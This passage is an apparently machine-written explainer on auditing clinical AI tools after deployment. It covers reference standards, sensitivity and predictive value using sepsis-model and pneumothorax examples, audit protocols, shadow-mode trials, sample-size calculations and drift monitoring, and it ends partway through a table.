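# Auditing clinical AI after deployment and disclosing anomalous results

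## What an audit of clinical AI is, and what counts as an anomalous result

Clinical AI is software trained on past patient data to do part of a clinician's work. Hospitals use three main kinds. Image readers mark what looks abnormal on a scan. A typical one flags pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, on chest X-rays. Risk scores turn a patient's record into a number. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the US records company Epic Systems, scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Language-model assistants write text, such as visit notes or advice. The company announcement *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes one that drafts radiology reports.

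An audit of a clinical AI tool is a structured, periodic review that compares the tool's outputs with a reference standard. The reference standard is the best available evidence of the true answer, whether pathology, the patient's outcome, or expert review. The auditor looks for anomalous results, which are outputs or patterns of outputs that are wrong, unsafe, outside the intended use, or produced for a medically irrelevant reason.

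That last clause means a correct answer can still be anomalous. The idea comes from *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), which adapts a general procedure for auditing AI to medicine. The paper counts a correct output from a plainly flawed process as an error, because such a process has a high risk of producing wrong outputs later.

### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

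People often use "evaluation", "audit" and "monitoring" interchangeably. The Royal College of Radiologists, the UK's professional body for radiologists, distinguishes them in its guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). Evaluation takes place before or at deployment and confirms that the tool performs as expected. An audit periodically compares the tool's outputs with a reference standard. Monitoring is continuous or routine observation of indicators that may show a change between audits.

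A hospital might evaluate the pneumothorax reader by running it on a few hundred old X-rays, then audit it twice a year by having radiologists re-read a sample. Between audits, it might watch the share of X-rays the software flags each week. If that share jumps, the software may have gone wrong, or the hospital may have taken in more chest injuries. The hospital can't tell which from the weekly figure alone, but it can find out by having radiologists re-read the images.

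There is also the matter of who does the work. Post-market surveillance is the manufacturer's legal duty to track its device in use. The hospital's monitoring is separate, and the Royal College of Radiologists places it with the radiology or oncology department that runs the tool. Neither party can do the other's job well. A manufacturer can pool incidents from all its customers, but privacy rules may keep patients' ethnicity or deprivation data out of its reach. A hospital holds the patient's whole record but sees only its own cases. Their remedies differ too: the developer can retrain the model, while the hospital can only add human checks, restrict the tool's use or switch it off. (The terms slip even in good documents. The College's own worked example of a hospital audit carries the name "post-market surveillance audit", so it pays to check who is actually doing the surveillance.)

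### Four measures, with real numbers

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates. If the tool is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% will turn out to have the condition.

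The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model shows how the first three are related. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. For each system, they chose the alert threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%, then calculated the other measures.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
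|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

In 1,000 Michigan encounters, about 41 involve sepsis, and the alert fires for 25 of them. It also fires for about 163 of the 959 patients without sepsis. Only 25 of the 188 alerts are therefore correct, a positive predictive value of 13%. A hospital can't judge an alert by its specificity alone. MetroHealth has the best specificity of the four but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer among its patients.

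The thresholds matter as much, since a score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan but not at Emory. Some of that difference is by design, because every site had tuned the model on its own past patients, but it means that a threshold borrowed from another hospital may be badly wrong. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital that uses the model to validate it locally. In August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using this version.

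An auditor should also ask which patients a published figure leaves out. On the developer's advice, the study discarded first-hour scores for patients who had no blood count yet, which excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. That is arguably harsh, because a warning adds little for a patient who is septic almost on arrival. But a hospital that counts every sepsis case in its own audit will get a lower figure than the paper's, even if the tool has not deteriorated.

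### What approval leaves unknown

When a hospital buys an authorised AI device, usually nobody has established whether it helps patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets most AI devices onto the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list, of which 1,195 (96%) had come through this route. The device used for comparison may have come through it too, so a gap in the evidence can carry over from one product to the next.

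In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials and publications about every AI device that the FDA had authorised up to December 5, 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication from the trial | 12 | 0.9% |
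| Patient outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Radiology is the starkest case, with 1,059 devices and three trials.

Abulibdeh and colleagues describe all 34 trials as prospective, meaning that they enrolled patients and followed them forward, but they class four as retrospective in their own breakdown, so 30 is the safer number. They found the trials through registry links in the FDA's summaries of each device, and they could not open every summary, so they will have missed some trials, along with any study that a manufacturer ran privately or never registered. They also didn't compare these devices with ordinary ones, so the census can't show that AI is worse than other medical technology in this respect. Even if the true number of trials were five times higher, though, seven devices in eight would have none.

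Weaker evidence is more common. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, describes a study in which 505 of 903 devices (56%) had some clinical performance study available at clearance. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 8.6% of devices in that specialty had a formal clinical trial, 68.6% had a retrospective analysis, and 22.8% had no clinical testing.

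In a typical retrospective analysis, the manufacturer runs the software on stored scans and compares the output with known diagnoses. This is a fair test of whether the software can recognise the disease in those scans, but it doesn't show what happens when clinicians act on the output, a scanner changes, or someone mistakenly uses the software on the wrong kind of patient. Few studies, even among the better ones, report results for particular groups. Only nine of the 34 registered trials reported any subgroup analysis, and three of those covered race or ethnicity.

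A maker's accuracy figures may not hold up at other sites. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a tool scores a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't; 0.5 is no better than chance. For the first version of the sepsis model, Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled the independent studies and found an AUC of 0.65. Individual outside validations ranged from 0.47, which is no better than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

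Auditors of language-model tools often have no approval file to consult. The FDA's list of AI-based medical devices had grown to 1,614 by September 2026, and none used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Some generative products, such as ones that summarise a radiologist's findings, can apparently go on sale without review under a looser FDA policy on decision-support software, described in a news report quoted by Discoveries in Health Policy (2025). In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should assess and monitor generative devices.

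A hospital audit supplements premarket testing but is a poor substitute for it. In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt certain radiology AI from 510(k) review, citing the limits of postmarket monitoring as one reason, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### Kinds of anomalous result

The simplest kind of anomalous result is a single wrong output. In an audit of a hip fracture detector that Liu and colleagues use as their running example, the software missed an extremely obvious fracture. Human readers tend to miss subtle findings or stop searching after they find one abnormality. Software fails differently, so an auditor shouldn't assume that it gets easy cases right.

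A tool can also be used on patients it was not intended for. The American College of Radiology warned in 2022 of an AI tool that had failed to detect bleeding inside a child's skull. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a similar illustrative case, in which a hospital uses software approved only for adults to move abnormal head scans up the radiologist's list. When a child with a bleed is scanned, the radiographer sees the abnormality but says nothing, assuming that the software will flag it, and the report comes hours late. The fault lay in sending children's scans to the same list and in staff not knowing the tool's limits, rather than in an algorithm misreading a scan.

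Other faults show only as a pattern across cases. The hip fracture detector had an overall error rate of 2.5%, but the auditors noticed that deformed or diseased bones kept appearing among the errors. They labelled every such hip in the data and found an error rate of 50% in that group. A pattern can also begin at a particular time. After a routine upgrade to the mammography system at one breast-screening site, the AI's recall rate (the share of women it would call back for more tests) tripled to nearly half of all studies, although the AI itself had not changed.

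A correct output can also be anomalous if the model reached it through a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. Liu and colleagues describe a pneumothorax model with an overall AUC of 0.87. The AUC was 0.94 on X-rays that showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, and 0.77 on X-rays without one. The model had partly learned to detect patients who had already been diagnosed and treated, and it did worse on untreated patients, for whom an alert matters most.

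The remaining kind depends on explanation methods, which are meant to show which input features or concepts led to a model's output. Feature attribution scores each pixel or variable by its influence on the output, and for an image the scores appear as a heat map. A counterfactual image is a generated version of a scan, altered so that the model changes its answer.

Suppose a chest X-ray model reports pneumonia and the radiologist agrees, but the heat map highlights the letter "L" that marks the patient's left side. The output is plausible, but the odd explanation may point to a shortcut. Researchers have shown that such side markers could mislead a COVID-19 detector. So far, however, the auditor has only a suspicion, whereas the chest drain case rests on measured accuracy with and without the drain.

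These anomalies come to light in different ways and oblige people to do different things.

| Anomalous result | How it comes to light | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Single wrong output | A clinician, a later test or the patient's course contradicts it | Correct the patient's care; report the event if it caused or nearly caused harm |
| Use outside the intended population | Someone compares the patients going through the tool with the manufacturer's intended-use statement | Change the workflow, even if every output so far was right |
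| Pattern in a subgroup or period | Someone counts errors by group and by date | Find the cause with the manufacturer; consider whether past patients need a review |
| Correct output through a shortcut | Someone measures accuracy with and without the suspect feature | Treat it with the same caution as an error |
| Plausible output with an odd explanation | Someone runs an explanation method and looks at the result | Test whether the model really relies on the odd feature |

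Shortcuts and odd explanations fit the reporting rules worst. The Royal College of Radiologists defines an adverse incident as an event that injured or almost injured someone, or that affected the diagnosis or treatment they could receive. A correct answer reached for a bad reason has not yet had any of these effects.

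## Setting up and running a routine audit

A routine audit is a scheduled search for anomalous results, most kinds of which are found only when somebody looks for them. The steps are simple, and the Royal College of Radiologists has published a practical list of them. But a hospital can follow most of them and still not know how many patients its software misses.

### The medical algorithmic audit

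In 2022, Liu and colleagues adapted for medicine a five-stage method that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues had designed for organisations auditing their own AI. The medical version is meant for hospitals as well as developers.

The auditor first scopes the audit by writing down the product's intended use and intended impact. The hip fracture detector was meant to find fractures at the top of the thigh bone, and the patient would then be admitted under the orthopaedic team. The hospital hoped this would lead to quicker surgery, fewer unnecessary scans and better recovery. Two hospitals may want different things from the same product, in which case they should measure its failures differently. The auditor also lists outcomes that should never happen, just as surgeons list operations on the wrong limb.

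In the mapping stage, the auditor charts the patient's path before and after the software and asks what could go wrong at each point. Engineers call this failure modes and effects analysis. The auditor scores each risk for severity, likelihood and how well existing checks would catch it, then ranks the risks by their combined scores. The hip fracture auditors scored severity from 1 (no injury, no action needed) to 4 (possible injury or death), and likelihood from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). They dropped the score for existing checks because staff could not easily have caught most of the failures. Liu and colleagues stress that the scores only rank the risks. They don't measure safety, and no cut-off makes a risk acceptable.

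Next the auditor collects material for the tests: dataset descriptions, earlier evaluations, the model's version, and a diagram showing how images get from the scanner to the model and which ones the system discards. The training data is a low priority, since a model can make almost no errors on it and still do badly in use. Suppliers rarely hand over their code, but a hospital gets most of the benefit of having the code if it can submit its own cases and see the outputs.

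Testing is the core of the audit, and it takes three forms:

- In exploratory error analysis, the auditor lays out all the known errors and looks for what they have in common. This is how the hip fracture auditors noticed the deformed bones.
- Subgroup testing compares performance across types of patient, and also across scanners or features such as a chest drain, which someone may have to label by hand.
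- Adversarial testing means altering the input on purpose to see how the model behaves in the worst case.

Subgroup results are tentative. An auditor who checks 20 small groups will probably find one that looks bad by chance, so Liu and colleagues recommend confirming any suspicious result in a larger sample.

Finally, the auditor compares the results with the original scope and recommends whether the tool should stay in use, and on what conditions. In the hip fracture audit, the auditors recommended watching patients with deformed bones more closely, and excluding them if the problem proved real. The auditor records all this in a summary report, along with a plan for the next audit.

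The paper leaves open who should do the work, which requires clinical, statistical and computing skills that no standard medical course teaches together.

### What has followed

Hospitals have been slow to adopt routine auditing. Chow, Lee and Wu interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in the spring of 2024 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025). Ten were not monitoring their AI, mainly because their projects had not got beyond early testing. All 16 had experience of AI or an interest in it, so radiologists in general were probably monitoring less.

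*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it built itself and that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff log failures as part of what the paper, citing the 2022 framework, calls an ongoing medical algorithm audit. They separate technical failures, in which the software produces nothing, from algorithmic failures, in which it produces something useless, such as an outline in the wrong place. Software can detect technical failures automatically, but a person usually has to notice algorithmic ones. Every algorithm also has an annual review. Most of these tools outline or measure organs for a human to check, so Mayo's experience is a better guide to keeping software working than to counting missed diagnoses.

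A statement by five radiology societies, described by the American College of Radiology (2024), sets yearly re-evaluation as the minimum. The Royal College of Radiologists' March 2026 guidance is more practical and has four steps: list the devices, decide what to monitor, collect the data, and act when something goes wrong. It is unclear how many hospitals do all this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in routine practice.

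### The inventory, the owner and the log

Since October 2024, UK regulations have required every provider to keep a register of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation. The register must list each product's company, brand name, current version, year of first installation and the year the current version went into use. The College suggests adding other AI devices, such as tools for MRI and ultrasound.

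The version is the entry most likely to matter in an audit. In one of the College's case studies, a department compared two versions of a tool that counts and measures lung nodules on CT. On the same scans, the versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. An audit that covered both versions without separating them would have averaged results from tools that performed differently.

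The alert threshold is also worth recording. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* tested a chest X-ray product at several confidence settings, and the product's sensitivity for pneumothorax fell from 70% at the lowest setting in the comparison to 30% at the highest. The computing environment can also affect results. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe a system for running imaging AI that six Canadian institutions have installed. They noticed that the same model could give different results under different versions of PyTorch, the software library it runs on. They now send each model with ten benchmark exams so that a hospital can check for the expected results before going live.

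The College wants one named person to be responsible for monitoring and to report regularly to the clinical director. A local protocol should set out who does each task and who receives the results. Naming someone is of little use, though, unless they have time for the work. One radiologist whom Chow and colleagues interviewed had done the job voluntarily, without pay or recognised time.

The owner needs a log. On the Canadian platform, every run leaves a record of the inputs, the outputs, the time, the model version and what the clinician did with the result. The platform also records jobs that could not run. In about six weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute, three models that read heart angiograms (X-ray films of the coronary arteries) received 607 jobs, and 92 failed because the study contained no images of the right type. Without an explicit failure message, a clinician could easily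 mistake a missing result for a normal one.

Hospitals also have to keep logs for longer than the time between audits, so a hospital that audits twice a year needs to keep them for well over six months. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated the monitoring of two chest X-ray products at two NHS trusts. Their platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days. That period had passed before they extracted the data from one trust, so they could report on image quality and the stability of the AI's outputs only at the other.

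Clinicians' responses are the weakest part of most logs. Many systems have a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, but the share of "agree" clicks is an unreliable measure of accuracy. One of Chow and colleagues' interviewees said that some radiologists click and some don't, and that "you often click the errors rather than the normals". In Montreal, clinicians rated 14.9% of the reports they received, and 78% of those ratings were positive, but Kadoury and colleagues say that such figures are not unbiased estimates of accuracy. Negative ratings can still help auditors find possible errors. Of 140 negative ratings, 41 cited a missed finding that mattered clinically, and 19 cited the wrong images or the wrong side of the body.

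### People, process and product

The College sorts what to monitor under three headings. "People" covers whether everyone uses the AI as intended, "process" covers whether it handles all the relevant images and returns results promptly, and "product" covers whether it finds what it should. The Mayo Clinic has had problems in all three areas.

The clinic's simplest failures were process failures, in which the weekly run count of two algorithms dropped to zero. In one case, technologists had changed the description attached to a type of brain scan, and the routing rules no longer matched it. In the other, a change to the IT systems had cut off a prostate tool, which the clinic then retired because it already had an alternative. Before it began formal monitoring in 2024, the clinic often learned of such failures from radiologists who were waiting for results.

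User error caused a sudden jump in use of a tool that measures body composition. One new user was approving its results by mistake while looking for another tool's. Approval allows a result into the patient's record, so the team corrected the user and rewrote its training materials.

The nearest example for product is an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck. Its repeated failures looked unrelated until the team pooled a year's cases and traced most of the failures to large images and thin slices, which often came from a new type of CT scanner. When the algorithm failed, specialists had to outline the arteries from scratch, which took a median of 44 minutes, compared with 19 minutes to correct the AI's version.

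Comparing outputs with a reference standard would have missed the algorithms that were not running, since they produced no outputs. Counting each algorithm's runs every week takes almost no effort and should come before any study of accuracy.

### A hypothetical audit of 10,000 chest X-rays

Accuracy takes more work to audit. In one audit cycle, a hypothetical hospital's software checks 10,000 chest X-rays for pneumothorax, and 200 of them actually show one. The software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

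| Hypothetical hospital | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 180 out of 670, or about 27%. A value this low is normal for a rare condition. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* reports a positive predictive value of 23% for a product with the same specificity, used in patients with the same 2% rate of pneumothorax.

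The auditor starts without this table, and the College describes two ways of filling it in. In the simple audit, someone pulls every X-ray the AI flagged over a set period, checks each flag against the image and the radiologist's report, and calculates the positive predictive value. For the hypothetical hospital, this means checking 670 X-rays, and it gives the correct value of 27%.

Reviewing only flagged scans can't reveal any of the 20 misses, because the software didn't flag them. A department that audits this way can't measure its software's sensitivity, however careful the review. Suppose the hospital had 400 patients with a pneumothorax and the software missed 220 of them. The auditor would still find 180 correct flags and 490 false alarms, and would still report that 27% of flags were correct, although the sensitivity would be 45% instead of 90%.

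Auditors can check for missed cases by re-reading a random sample of the unflagged scans. Suppose a radiologist re-reads 300 of the 9,330 and finds no missed pneumothorax. By a common rule of thumb, an event that has not occurred in *n* tries could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% interval). Here that is 3/300, or 1%, which would mean about 93 missed patients among the 9,330. With 180 caught and 93 missed, the sensitivity would be 66%, so the radiologist can't tell from this sample whether the tool is very good or mediocre.

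The auditor should also expect a clean sample. Of the 9,330 unflagged scans, 20 (about 0.2%) are misses, so a random sample of 300 has a slightly better than even chance of containing none of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the radiologist would have to re-read about 1,300 scans.

Routine audits will matter more if AI starts to report scans without a human. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider letting software sign off normal chest X-rays, which UK rules currently forbid. Hospitals usually check the AI against the radiologist's report, but these X-rays would not have one. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI classifies as normal. The idea is sound, but hospitals would need to sample thousands of X-rays to learn much about how often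 the AI misses a rare finding.

### Choosing the reference standard

As long as radiologists still report every scan, a hospital can use their reports to look for the AI's misses with less work. In the College's in-depth audit, software searches all the radiology reports for mentions of pneumothorax, excluding phrases such as "no pneumothorax". The auditor then compares the reports with the AI's outputs, and ideally an expert radiologist settles each discrepancy. If a report describes a pneumothorax on a scan the AI didn't flag, the AI probably missed it.

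Text searches make mistakes because radiologists word their reports differently and sometimes hedge. The College accepts these searches for screening and for following trends, but recommends manual review when a hospital is calculating sensitivity or specificity.

The deeper problem is using the radiologist's report as the reference standard. The College prefers pathology or the patient's final outcome, and treats the report or follow-up imaging as a fallback. Most departments start with the fallback. Comparing the AI with the report was the most common method among the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed, which is understandable because the reports already exist.

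Radiologists miss things too, so nobody should assume that the report is right. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* also graded the radiologists' written reports and found that they had caught 70% of pneumothoraces, the same share as the AI at its most sensitive setting. All the sensitivities are multiples of 10%, so the figure is probably based on about ten cases, which is too few to judge radiologists in general.

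Suppose that the radiologists at the hypothetical hospital and the software each miss 20 of the 200 pneumothoraces, including ten that both miss. For simplicity, suppose too that the radiologists never report a pneumothorax that isn't there.

| The 200 hypothetical pneumothoraces | Software flags it | Software does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Report mentions it | 170 | 10 |
| Report does not mention it | 10 | 10 |

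The auditor finds 510 discrepancies: ten pneumothoraces that only the radiologists found, ten that only the software found, and 490 false alarms. An expert correctly reviews all of them. The audit has now confirmed 190 pneumothoraces, of which the software flagged 180, so the auditor calculates a sensitivity of 95%. The true sensitivity is 90%, because the software and the radiologists both missed the pneumothorax in another ten patients. Those cases produced no discrepancy to review, so the auditor counted them as true negatives.

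It is hard to say how large this group is in practice. Liu and colleagues expect software and humans to make rather different errors, which would keep it small. But a faint pneumothorax on a poor image is hard for anyone to see, and software trained on radiologists' reports may have learned to miss the same things they do. A hospital can't find out by reviewing discrepancies, because shared errors don't produce any.

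An audit can look for missed pneumothoraces using evidence that doesn't depend on how the AI or the radiologist read the X-ray. Some patients with an unflagged X-ray will have had a CT scan the same day or a chest drain soon afterwards, and checking these patients should find far more misses per hour than re-reading scans at random. This method will favour serious cases, since a small pneumothorax may heal without treatment, so it is still worth re-reading a modest random sample of the scans on which the AI and radiologist agreed. Whoever re-reads that sample should see neither the AI's output nor the original report.

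### Shadow mode and the enhanced detection rate

The College's pneumothorax protocol has two phases. The tool first runs in shadow mode, where it processes live cases but clinicians can't see its results. The audit then repeats once the tool is in clinical use.

Shadow mode protects patients from the AI's mistakes and protects the audit by keeping the radiologists' reports independent of the AI. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation that started this way. Because the outputs could not affect care, local governance teams were able to approve it as a service evaluation. The results then informed the settings and safety documents for later use.

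Researchers often call this a silent trial. Several of the people behind the 2022 audit have since written about it, including McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), whose *Artificial intelligence in context* describes the lack of evidence on how tools perform locally as a major gap. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that this phase has received less attention than either development or formal clinical evaluation. The review found huge variation in how teams run these trials and what they measure, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A hospital's statement that it ran a tool in shadow mode therefore means little unless it also gives the length of the trial, the number of positive cases and the reference standard.

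For this phase, the College proposes calculating the enhanced detection rate, which estimates how many extra cases the AI could have caught. The auditor has an expert review the scans that the AI flagged but the radiologist reported as clear, then divides the number confirmed to show a pneumothorax by the total number of confirmed pneumothoraces in the dataset. At the hypothetical hospital, this gives 10 out of 190, or 5.3%.

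This rate is more useful than sensitivity for purchasing decisions, because software that finds only what radiologists already find adds little, however sensitive it is. It may still find things sooner, which the protocol measures separately. But the rate is slightly too high, because its denominator omits the ten patients whom everybody missed; the true figure is 10 out of 200, or 5%. It also measures what the AI could have added if radiologists had accepted every correct flag. At this hospital, the ten useful flags are mixed with 490 false ones, and a tired radiologist may dismiss some of the useful ones too.

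The College's protocol classifies a case as a false positive if the AI flags a pneumothorax that the report doesn't confirm. Taken literally, this would include the ten pneumothoraces that the software caught and the reports missed. Expert review therefore has to come before classification.

That review can be quick. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared AI findings with the reports of 25,104 chest X-rays at two hospitals and found discrepancies in 5,289. An outside radiologist reviewed all of these in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and identified 47 X-rays with clinically important findings that had not been reported. Most discrepancies were plainly false, and some arose only because a report used vague wording such as "known extensive disease". The 47 may be an undercount, because three seconds is little time to spot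 something a colleague has overlooked. Nobody reviewed the other 19,815 X-rays, on which the software found no disagreement.

Every patient in the numerator of the enhanced detection rate has a condition that no one reported. The audit protocol should therefore specify, before shadow mode starts, how and how quickly the auditor will give these patients' names to the clinical team. A batch review at the end of three months would be too late for many of these patients.

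### Auditing the tool in live use

Once clinicians can see the AI's results, the audit has to change because their reports are no longer an independent check. A radiologist may write "pneumothorax" because the AI suggested it, or leave it out because the AI didn't. This makes agreement between the report and the AI hard to interpret.

In a simulation by Luis and colleagues, four readers at each of two trusts accepted or rejected the AI's output on 180 chest X-rays, over ten sessions in three months. Agreement with the AI stayed flat at one trust and rose at the other, from about 70% at the start to about 83% by the tenth session, according to their statistical model. The abstract says this suggests "evolving automation bias", the habit of following a machine even when it is wrong. The body of the paper is rightly more careful. The study had no reference standard, so the rise could mean that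 readers were growing complacent or that they were learning when to trust the AI. The two groups also differed in other ways. The readers whose agreement rose were trainee radiologists who fitted the work around their clinical duties, while the others were experienced radiographers who had dedicated time for it.

The College's protocol addresses part of the problem by using the emergency department's notes. For patients with a confirmed pneumothorax, the auditor checks whether the emergency doctors had recognised it before the radiology report arrived, then compares the proportion recognised early in shadow mode with the proportion in live use. If the proportion is higher in live use, the AI may be helping where speed matters. A before-and-after comparison can't prove this, because staff and patients change too, but unlike agreement, it measures something that matters to the patient.

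### How many scans, and when to act

For tracking change over time, the College allows a short cut. The auditor may not need to establish the truth in every case, provided that the method stays the same from one cycle to the next. The usual measure is the disagreement rate, the share of cases in which the AI's output and the clinician's report differ. (A shadow cycle and a live cycle are not comparable in this way, because the radiologists have begun to see the output.)

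The College gives an illustration in which the disagreement rate for pneumothorax cases rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, prompting a targeted review and closer monitoring until someone understands the cause. It leaves sample sizes to local decision, and whether the rise means anything depends on them. With 400 scans in each cycle, 3% and 8% are 12 and 32 disagreements. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of

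√(0.03 × 0.97 / 400 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 400) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points.

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so the true rise is probably between about 2 and 8 points. With 100 scans per cycle, the same percentages are 3 and 8 disagreements, and the interval runs from about −1 to 11 points, which includes zero, so the rise could easily be chance.

The table shows the same calculation for three sample sizes. It also shows how the hospital would fare with a simple rule of investigating whenever the rate reaches 6%.

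| Scans per cycle | Disagreements | 95% interval for the rise | Chance of a false alarm if the true rate is still 3% | Chance of missing a true rise to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3, then 8 | −1 to 11 points | 8% | 18% |
| 400 | 12, then 32 | 2 to 8 points | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 30, then 80 | 3 to 7 points | Under 0.1% | Under 1% |

If a hospital can audit only 100 scans per cycle, its rule will miss nearly one in five real rises. It could pool results across several cycles or with other hospitals that use the same version, or look only for larger changes.

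The auditor should choose the denominator as carefully as the sample size. If the rate covers only patients with a pneumothorax, the hypothetical hospital has about 200 of them per cycle, and a rise from 3% to 8% would have a confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 9.4 points. Counting all 10,000 X-rays provides plenty of data, but the resulting rate can be misleading. The hospital's 510 disagreements come to 5.1%, and nearly all are false alarms. If the software stopped flagging anything, the only disagreements left would be the 180 pneumothoraces in the radiologists' reports. The disagreement rate would fall to 1.8%, which would look like an improvement on a dashboard. The auditor should therefore count scans that only the AI called positive separately from scans that only the radiologist called positive.

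Subgroups contain even fewer patients. Suppose ten of the 200 patients also have emphysema, a lung disease whose air pockets can look like a pneumothorax, and the software finds nine of the ten. The sensitivity is again 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* sensibly proposes that when a group has too few events for a stable estimate, the hospital's committee should record a gap in the evidence instead of inferring that the tool is safe. The committee may also require extra review by radiologists for those patients.

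All these limits work best if the hospital sets them before it has any results. After a bad cycle it is easy to find a plausible excuse, such as a busy winter, a new registrar or an unlucky sample, and the people weighing it may be the ones who bought the software. The College leaves local governance meetings to set audit frequency, sample size and thresholds in proportion to the clinical risk. Liu and colleagues go further for high-risk uses and suggest hard stops, which are minimum performance levels agreed in advance with everyone concerned. If the tool falls below one, the hospital switches it off at once.

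For the hypothetical hospital, the written plan might require 400 randomly chosen scans per cycle, an investigation if disagreement reaches 6%, and a hard stop if sensitivity falls below 80%. The rule for the hard stop should refer to the confidence interval as well as the estimate. If measured sensitivity is 82% with 200 confirmed cases, the true value could well be under 80%, and the plan should specify whether this result triggers the stop.

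## Detecting drift and doubtful single results between audits

A hospital that audits its software twice a year could go nearly six months without noticing that the software has got worse. Checking more often is hard because someone has to establish the true answer for each case, which machine-learning researchers call a label, and labels often arrive late. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score that predicts whether a patient will go into hospital or die within 90 days, so it can't fully check a score for three months. Breast screening takes longer because some missed cancers are found only between screening rounds. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used 39 months of follow-up to count them.

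In the meantime, the hospital can monitor figures that don't require labels. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests tracking turnaround time and the share of scans that the AI flags. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing models, adds the input data and the model's confidence. Some teams also track changes in feature attributions.

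| What to watch | A problem it may reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages, scanner models and image contrast | A new scanner produces images unlike the old ones | A new treatment that changes outcomes but not the inputs |
| Flag rate | After an upgrade, the AI flags far more scans | Extra false alarms that offset extra misses |
| Turnaround time | Results arrive too late to help with urgent cases | Wrong results that arrive on time |
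| Model confidence | More scores fall close to the alert threshold | Confident mistakes |

None of these figures measures accuracy. A jump in one of them is a reason to pull some cases and look at them.

### Changes in the patients and changes in the link to disease

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three forms of drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the chance of disease for a patient with given inputs stays the same. In concept drift, that chance changes while the inputs stay the same. In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look the same as before.

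Suppose a model predicts readmission only from whether a patient lives alone, giving a 20% risk for those who do and 5% for everyone else. The table shows 1,000 patients before any change, after more patients who live alone start coming to the hospital, and after the hospital starts visiting such patients at home.

| | Before | More patients live alone | Home visits begin |
|---|---|---|---|
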